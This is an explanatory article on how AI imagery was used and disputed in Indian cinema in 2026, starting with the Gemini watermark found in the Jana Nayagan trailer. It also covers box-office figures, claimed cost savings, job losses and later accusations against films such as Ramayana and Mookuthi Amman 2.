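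It is mildly suspicious that the makers did not defend these images with a short statement and a breakdown reel, as they could have if artists had made them all by hand. But producers rarely argue with bad reviews while a film is still in cinemas, and these producers were also dealing with a leak and a political row.

The film has been on the streaming service ZEE5 since 21 August, so outsiders can examine individual frames. A SynthID check might identify some images from Gemini, but nobody seems to have published one for either the film or the trailer. The finished film probably contains some AI-generated imagery, because several critics pointed to it and some of their examples overlap. The amount is unknown, and Abrams's description of it as being "throughout" the film is one critic's impression.

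### The box office

The film took about ₹80 crore in India on its first day, though three of Vijay's earlier films, including *The Greatest of All Time*, had opened higher. Its worldwide total reached about ₹220 crore by 29 July and ₹300 crore by 6 August. Estimates of the final total range from ₹311 crore, from the trade site Box Office India, to ₹325 crore.

These figures are gross takings, the total that people paid for tickets. Tax and the cinemas' share come out of that before the distributors and the producer receive anything. The film's budget was between ₹300 crore and ₹500 crore, so KVN probably could not have recovered its costs from cinemas alone, but it also sold the music and streaming rights. It is therefore uncertain whether the film made a loss, and an India Today article at the end of July argued that it was not a flop.

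If the film's total was disappointing, the leak is the most obvious explanation other than the AI imagery, so the total alone would not show that the imagery had kept people away. In April one cinema owner told Variety India (2026) that the film might collect half of what its makers had intended. The distributor Tirupur Subramaniam put the possible loss at ₹300 crore to ₹400 crore across cinemas, television and streaming. Both figures were guesses made months before the release by people whose business suffers from piracy. Daily Thanthi reported that the film surfaced online again on the day it opened.

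Amazon Prime Video had agreed to pay about ₹121 crore for the streaming rights. On 12 March, the press reported that it had pulled out because of the delay over the film's certificate. Later accounts blamed the leak, but that happened four weeks after the withdrawal was reported.

Vijay's new office could have raised or lowered ticket sales. Loyalty gave supporters of his party a reason to buy tickets, and Mathew's favourable review in The Quint, *'Jana Nayagan' Review*, called the advance bookings "mind-boggling" despite the leak. Others may have been less interested in a campaign film after the campaign ended. Akkshay Rathie, another cinema owner, had told Variety India in April that the film would become "slightly contextually irrelevant", and The News Minute compared the film to a campaign video released several months too late.

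The A certificate the film received in July probably reduced its audience too, because it barred everyone under 18. In January the High Court had ordered a UA 16+ certificate, which would have let teenagers and families attend. The film also missed the Pongal holiday and opened on an ordinary Thursday.

Reviews ranged from Abrams's zero to the 4.5 stars out of five that the news agency IANS awarded in Prokerala's *Jana Nayagan (Movie Review)* (2026). In August, Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, counted only two of ten critics as positive. Its audience score was much higher, at 62% of more than 100 verified ratings. Those ratings come from people who chose to buy a ticket, many of them presumably fans. They show that plenty of viewers enjoyed the film whatever they thought of its images, but they don't cover people who stayed at home.

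Critics who disliked the film gave several reasons, and most wrote far more about its length, plot and speeches than about AI. Readers put off by these reviews may therefore have had reasons other than the AI.

The timing of the sales also doesn't show whether the visuals kept people away. The film earned roughly two-thirds of its total in its first week, but a star's fans tend to go at once, so takings would have dropped quickly even without bad word of mouth about the visuals. People who booked before 23 July had not read the reviews, though they could have seen the leaked copy or remembered the trailer. Separating these influences would have required asking people who did not go why they stayed away, and no such survey is known.

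## AI in Indian film-making during 2026

AI was probably spreading rapidly through Indian film-making in January, but the Gemini star that some people took as a sign of this was weak evidence. It showed only that somebody working on one trailer had used Gemini at least once. Many AI tools leave no visible mark, and viewers never see the marks that editors remove before release. The number of marks that viewers notice therefore depends on which software crews use and how carefully they check their work, as well as on how common AI is.

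Industry reports and film companies' statements are better evidence, though most of the statements come from companies that sell AI tools or AI films and have a reason to exaggerate.

### How common AI had become

The highest estimate comes from Dipankar Mukherjee, head of the Mumbai company Studio Blo, in The Hollywood Reporter India's *The AI Revolution Hollywood is Fearing is Already Here*. He said around 80% of Indian films already use AI extensively in pre-visualisation, the stage at which a director plans shots with sketches or rough animation. Mukherjee sells a tool that turns a director's list of shots into a storyboard, so this is a company claim. India released over 1,900 films in 2025, according to *Stories, scale and impact* (2026), an annual industry report by the consultancy EY and the business federation FICCI. Mukherjee's estimate would mean about 1,500 films a year, many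 of them small regional-language productions that he is unlikely to know much about.

Even if he is right, a film could count towards the 80% without having any AI images on screen, because pre-visualisation produces pictures that only the crew sees.

Films made mostly or wholly with AI were still rare. Twenty in a year would be about 1% of releases. In December *Daily Thanthi* reported that *Avira*, billed as India's first full-length AI film, would reach cinemas on the 25th, but the makers of *Love You* and *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* had already made similar claims.

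The AI image that upset viewers in January fell between these two extremes, because it appeared in the publicity for an otherwise ordinary film. None of these figures measures how often that happens. Company forecasts don't help much either, because they use broad categories. Vikram Malhotra, founder of Abundantia, the company behind *Chiranjeevi Hanuman*, expects AI-generated or AI-assisted content to bring in a third of the company's revenue within three years. If Mukherjee's estimate is even roughly correct, most Indian films could already be called "assisted".

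The Reuters report with Malhotra's forecast, which Dawn published as *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry* (2026), described Indian studios as using AI "at a scale unseen elsewhere". It supported this with examples, including AI features, AI dubbing and the new ending of *Raanjhanaa*, rather than a count. Dominic Lees, who researches AI and film at the University of Reading, told Reuters that AI film-making would shift to India if its film-makers could deliver what they were promising.

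Many of these examples date from 2025 or earlier, so AI was already well established in Indian film-making when the Gemini watermark appeared in the Jana Nayagan trailer. The watermark was one small sign of a change that people in the industry had been discussing openly for at least a year.

### What it saved

Studios had a financial reason to try AI. Dawn cited figures from the consultancy Ormax Media showing that the number of cinemagoers fell from 1.03 billion in 2019 to 832 million in 2025. Box-office revenue still reached a record $1.4 billion in 2025, but it depended on a few hits and higher ticket prices.

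Estimates of how much AI saves vary widely. Pinto (2025), in the Financial Express, collected forecasts from executives at an industry summit in Mumbai. exchange4media's *High Costs, Long Timelines* quoted an executive named Malhotra on much larger savings. AnimationXpress' *FICCI EY Report 2026* summarised the annual industry report's findings on visual effects.

| Who gave the figure | Saving | What it covers | Kind of figure |
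|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Regulapati, head of the AI studio Galleri5 | Four-fifths of the cost, three-quarters of the time | Mythology and fantasy | Company claim |
| Vijay Subramaniam, whose Collective group owns Galleri5 | $50 million instead of $200 million | A story on the same scale | Company's hypothetical example |
| Malhotra, in exchange4media | 50–90% of the budget | AI compared with ordinary effects or live action | Company claim |
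| Dipankar Mukherjee, Studio Blo | 6–12 months instead of two to three years | An AI feature compared with an animated one | Company claim |
| Executives quoted by Pinto | 30–40% of content costs | Studios and production companies, over two years | Forecast |
| FICCI–EY report | Up to 40% of the time | Clean-up and similar effects tasks | Industry report |

Even companies in the same group give different figures for the cost of using AI. Regulapati's figure is a fifth of the usual cost and Subramaniam's example is a quarter, but in 2025 Subramaniam said that AI cut the cost "on the ground" to a hundredth. These figures can't all refer to the same costs.

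The FICCI–EY figure is the most useful for an ordinary film such as *Jana Nayagan*, because it concerns tasks that effects companies do every day. It is also an upper limit. The report's higher figures, 55% to 65% for science fiction, fantasy and horror, come from global surveys and apply to rotoscoping, in which an artist traces the outline of an actor or object so that something else can go behind it.

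Such savings are modest relative to a film's whole budget. According to the same report, the biggest Indian films spend 25% to 30% of their budgets on visual effects and other improvements to the picture after filming. If AI cut all of this spending by 40%, the film would cost 10% to 12% less. A mid-budget film, which spends 10% to 15% of its budget on the same work, would save 4% to 6%. These estimates are generous, because AI speeds up only some of the tasks, and a task that takes 40% less time may not cost 40% less.

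One estimate puts the budget of *Jana Nayagan* at ₹380 crore. By the same calculation, the saving on a film of that size would be at most ₹38 crore to ₹46 crore, about a fifth of Vijay's reported fee. To save 50% to 90%, a producer would have to do without much of the filming, the sets and the highly paid actors. One executive quoted by exchange4media listed less dependence on actors and "their tantrums and entourage costs" among the attractions of AI.

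Reuters reported that Indian audiences had often reviewed AI content harshly even when it sold. India's largest cinema chain, PVR Inox, sold 35% of the available tickets for the altered Tamil version of *Raanjhanaa* in August 2025, 12 percentage points above the chain's average for the year. Some people may have gone out of curiosity about the dispute, and a re-release with few screenings is easier to fill than a new film with many. Still, the sales show that a public dispute about AI does not always keep audiences away.

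### What AI did and what people still did

AI was most useful for making pictures that help a crew plan. The cinematographer Siddharth Diwan wanted golden moonlight for a mythological epic and could not explain it to colleagues in words, so he generated images to show them. Aanand L. Rai, who had objected strongly to the new ending of *Raanjhanaa*, used AI to plan shots for his next film, *Tere Ishk Mein*. Planning pictures can also end up in an edit as placeholders, and the marketing site Storyboard18 thought the gun shot might have got into Vijay's trailer this way.

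Crews also used AI for parts of the picture that few viewers look at closely. Studio Blo generated the surroundings and secondary characters for an advertisement with the Hindi film stars Hrithik Roshan and Shraddha Kapoor. Diwan said his colleagues now considered using AI for jobs that used to be complex, such as crowds, background replacement and de-ageing.

Some of the "AI" in these accounts analyses recorded footage and doesn't generate anything. On the 2024 film *Jigra*, the colourist Sidharth Meer and his team used software that follows a face through a shot, so that they could subtly enhance the eyes of the actor Alia Bhatt. Without it, someone would have had to mark the eyes by hand in every frame, or 240 frames for a ten-second shot. Gemini, by contrast, can generate the footage itself. A producer who says that a film does or doesn't use AI could be referring to either kind of tool.

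De-ageing and dubbing apply AI to actors' faces and voices. The makers of the 2025 Malayalam film *Rekhachithram* fed more than a thousand old photographs of the star Mammootty, who is in his seventies, into an AI system to produce a younger version of him. The Hollywood Reporter India found no discernible backlash, and the film was a hit. Vijay's younger face in *The Greatest of All Time* had drawn mockery a few months earlier, so audiences seem to have judged de-ageing more by how it looked than by how it was done.

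In the same year, the makers of the Hindi action film *War 2* used a tool called VisualDub to alter the actors' lips and expressions, so that Roshan appears to speak Telugu. The streaming service JioHotstar has announced plans to use voice cloning and lip-syncing across its library of films, series and sports commentary.

Performances and dialogue remained the hardest things to automate. Rahi Anil Barve made the 80-minute *Mann-Pishach* for less than ₹33,000, but he filmed two actors on his phone, then used AI to generate their costumes and surroundings. Because the software was poor at facial expressions and speech, he wrote the film without spoken dialogue and added a narrator. The director Shakun Batra also expected films to combine actors performing for a camera with AI-generated settings. According to the Screenwriters Association, many writers use chatbots at some stage of their work,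 but most do not use them to generate scripts.

A short shot of somebody loading a gun avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody speaks and the face hardly matters.

### Jobs and pay

Many Indian visual effects workers lost their jobs in 2025, but AI was not obviously the main cause. The international effects group Technicolor shut down, putting up to 2,000 people in Bengaluru out of work, according to AnimationXpress. Jellyfish Pictures also closed, cutting over 100 jobs in Mumbai. Indian visual effects revenue had already fallen 14% in 2024, according to AnimationXpress' *FICCI EY Report 2025*, which listed AI among several pressures on the industry worldwide, along with the pandemic, the Hollywood writers' strike and rising costs.

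Indian film-makers' choices had little to do with most of this. Domestic clients provide only 10% to 15% of the revenue of India's effects and animation companies, according to VFX Voice's *The Indian VFX Industry a Major Global Force*, which attributes the industry's growth to cheap labour. An artist in Bengaluru is more likely to lose work to an American studio's spending cuts than to a Tamil producer's use of Gemini. AI could still do the industry a lot of damage through foreign clients, because they send India the repetitive tasks that software now does faster.

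According to the FICCI–EY report, clients paid less for effects work in 2025, and companies adopted AI to cope. AI is more often described as the cause of falling prices, and each could reinforce the other. However, Indian producers ordered more effects, two foreign companies expanded into Hyderabad, and animation and effects together grew by 1.6%. These figures cover companies, so they do not show what happened to artists' wages.

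The Hollywood Reporter India counted roughly 20,000 freelancers in dubbing and described AI as an existential threat to their trade, because it costs far less and may become indistinguishable from a human voice. Amarinder Singh Sodhi of the Association of Voice Artists said, "If AI takes over, we are finished." Ghazal Khanna, who dubs for Netflix, estimated that AI had already replaced 70% to 80% of the brand voices in major Indian commercials. This is one artist's impression and covers advertising, where a voice may have to read only a line or two. She put average pay at around ₹3,000 a day and said AI dubbing also removes the need for a studio, a dubbing director, a coordinator who finds the voices and often an engineer.

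Screenwriters new to the profession were the first to lose work. The screenwriters' association said that the research, transcription and translation jobs that used to support them had become scarcer. It asked that AI companies get writers' consent before training on their work, take out licences and pay fairly, and it submitted its views to a government consultation on AI and copyright. Rai took his proposal for directors' contracts to the Producers Guild and the directors' association.

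None of these demands would have affected the shot in the *Jana Nayagan* trailer much. Requiring consent for training would apply to Google, and Rai's clause would protect a director from a producer, but neither would require a film company to disclose an AI image or to pay an artist who might otherwise have made it. The Hollywood Reporter India also said India had no unions powerful enough to slow the technology.

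### *Ramayana*, *Jailer 2* and *Dada*

In the autumn, audiences suspected one big film after another of using AI. The most expensive was *Ramayana*, Nitesh Tiwari's Hindi version of the ancient epic, which reportedly cost ₹4,000 crore, about ten times the figure Deccan Herald gave for *Jana Nayagan*. Its star, Ranbir Kapoor, was already defending the effects in August. Sunrise Radio's *People Think Someone's Just Used AI* (2026) took its title from his complaint, and Bollywood Hungama's *Ranbir Kapoor hits back at Ramayan VFX critics* (2026) quoted him on the "countless hours of work" by artists over several years.

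The producer, Namit Malhotra, offered a different explanation, complaining that his team was spending years and millions of dollars on images for the big screen that people then judged on their phones (Fernandes 2026, *Quite Funny*). A small, compressed picture loses much of its detail, which could explain why the trailer looked disappointing, but this does not show how the images were made. Malhotra also runs DNEG, an effects company that worked on the film, so he was defending its work as well as the film.

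The English-dubbed trailer for *Ramayana* drew more criticism in October. Jha (2026), in *Ramayana’s Trailer Exposes VFX Flaws*, reported that some viewers disliked the effects, the music and the English voices. Those complaints were not necessarily about AI, but on 22 October, Hindustan Times' *National Award-winning VFX expert Arun Kumar says criticism around Ramayana, Jailer 2* (2026) reported that people had accused the makers of *Ramayana*, *Jailer 2* and *Dada* of using AI in their promotional material.

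It is unclear which images from *Jailer 2*, a Tamil film with Rajinikanth, or *Dada* people meant, and whether either film's makers replied. The expert in the headline was C. B. Arun Kumar, a dean at Pearl Academy, a design and media college. He blamed the criticism on growing confusion between CGI and AI.

Even professional critics who reviewed *Jana Nayagan* in July disagreed about whether its robots were CGI or AI. But Kumar's argument doesn't show that the three films avoided AI, because viewers who cannot tell the two apart may miss real uses of AI as well as mistake CGI for it. A single shot can also contain both, in which case neither label is fully right.

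The argument continued when *Ramayana* opened for the Diwali festival in November. Dhar (2026) wrote in *Ramayana’s VFX Verdict* that people could not discuss the film without discussing its effects. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that some viewers were calling the images AI-made. Jagran (2026) reported that Faisal Malik, who plays the giant Kumbhakarna, replied angrily that such critics did not know the difference between AI and CGI.

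Malik and Kapoor could speak about what they saw on set, but actors are seldom present when artists finish the effects months later. Kapoor's phrase "just used AI" suggests that he heard an accusation of laziness, which he answered by describing hard work. But artists can work for years on a film that also contains some generated images, so even an accurate account of their work would not have shown that the film didn't use AI.

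### *Mookuthi Amman 2*

The teaser for *Mookuthi Amman 2*, a Tamil film directed by Sundar C and starring Nayanthara as a goddess, came out on 14 September. Gulte's Telugu edition wrote that the effects in the film, titled *Mahashakthi* in Telugu, looked so unnatural that the makers had clearly overused AI. It added that audiences who used Gemini and ChatGPT themselves had become more perceptive, so careless film-makers were bound to get caught. It acknowledged that the makers might have used such images only for the teaser.

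The trailer revived the accusation that *Mookuthi Amman 2* was mostly AI. At an event in Chennai shortly before the release on 6 November, Sundar C answered that only 15 of the film's roughly 3,000 CGI shots, or about 0.5%, used AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar C slams claims of Nayanthara's Mookuthi Amman 2 being majorly AI* (2026). He credited the rest to Tamil artists and said that people were ignoring their hard work.

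Reports disagree about the details. Outlook India's *Mookuthi Amman 2* (2026) put the effects team at nearly 400 artists, while Kumar (2026), in *A Day Will Come When Films Are Made Without Shooting*, gave around 800 technicians, who had worked for more than a year. One count may cover only a single company or stage of the work. Daily Thanthi (2026) reported 15 "scenes" rather than shots. A scene can contain dozens of shots, so this would make the share much larger, but the Tamil word it used can mean either, and "shots" fits better with a total of 3,000.

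The size of the team also gives a rough idea of pay. Gulte's Telugu edition repeated talk in Chennai of a ₹100 crore budget. If 30% of that, the top of the FICCI–EY range, went on effects, 800 people would have shared at most ₹30 crore for over a year's work, since the effects companies also had to pay for offices, computers and software. That is ₹3.75 lakh (₹375,000) each, or around ₹31,000 a month. More probably, many of them worked on the film for only part of the time, or the budget was higher than people said.

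The figure of 15 is a claim by Sundar C, who directed the film, and no list of the shots is known. It also depends on what he meant by using AI. He was probably counting shots with generated images. If he had included those in which software helped to trace an outline or clean up a background, the number would almost certainly have been higher, because the FICCI–EY report found those tools to be routine.

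Sundar C and his critics could both be right, because he was talking about the whole film, while they had seen only a teaser and a trailer. A trailer as long as the one for *Jana Nayagan* would have about 55 to 90 shots. If it included all 15 AI shots, they would make up 17% to 27% of the trailer, despite being only 0.5% of the effects shots in the film. There is no evidence that the makers did this, but spectacular images tend to end up in trailers.

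At the same event or soon afterwards, Sundar C also predicted that films might one day need no shooting. Actors would permit the use of their faces and voices, and AI would create the scenes, locations and backgrounds. This was in tension with his defence of the technicians, since he had praised them for making much of what he expected AI to create.

### *Vrushakarma*

In early December, some viewers of *Vrushakarma*, a Telugu supernatural thriller by Karthik Dandu starring Naga Chaitanya, objected to what they saw as extensive AI imagery, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vrushakarma Draws Flak Over AI Visuals, Stretched Climax* (2026). A few joked that the hero was fighting an AI-generated Demogorgon, the monster from the American series *Stranger Things*. Others thought the computer-generated sequences lacked polish, and some liked the film. It is unclear whether the filmmakers have responded.

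The joke combines two complaints, that the monster looked artificial and that it looked familiar. Neither is good evidence of AI. Image generators often produce creatures that resemble famous ones because they learn from existing pictures, but human designers have also long borrowed from each other's monsters.

### Judging by appearance

In the known reports of these autumn disputes, viewers relied on how the pictures looked and had no mark like the Gemini star to point to. In January they could name the software and the exact second at which its mark appeared, and KVN removed the mark without contesting it. The people behind the autumn films were also much more willing to talk, perhaps because a denial was easier to make. Sundar C, for example, could insist on 15 shots without having to explain a logo in one of them.

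Gulte's Telugu edition suggested that some viewers may have become better at recognising AI because they now make AI images themselves, though practice also makes people quicker to suspect it. But Kumar cited viral AI videos connected with the Telugu star Mahesh Babu and the *Ramayana* that looked strikingly realistic. If good AI can pass for film and poor CGI can pass for AI, then viewers who go by appearance are mostly sorting good effects from bad ones and calling the bad ones AI.

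If a film contains little AI, many of the shots that even a skilled viewer labels as AI would be CGI. Suppose a viewer recognises 90% of AI shots and mistakes only 5% of CGI shots for AI, which is probably better than most people could manage. If Sundar C's figures are correct, that viewer would correctly label about 14 of the 15 AI shots in his film but also mislabel about 149 of the other 2,985, so only about one label in twelve would be right. If half of the 3,000 shots used AI, the same viewer would correctly label 1,350 and mislabel 75, so about 95% of the labels would be right. One would therefore need to know roughly how much AI was in a film before knowing how far to trust such a viewer.
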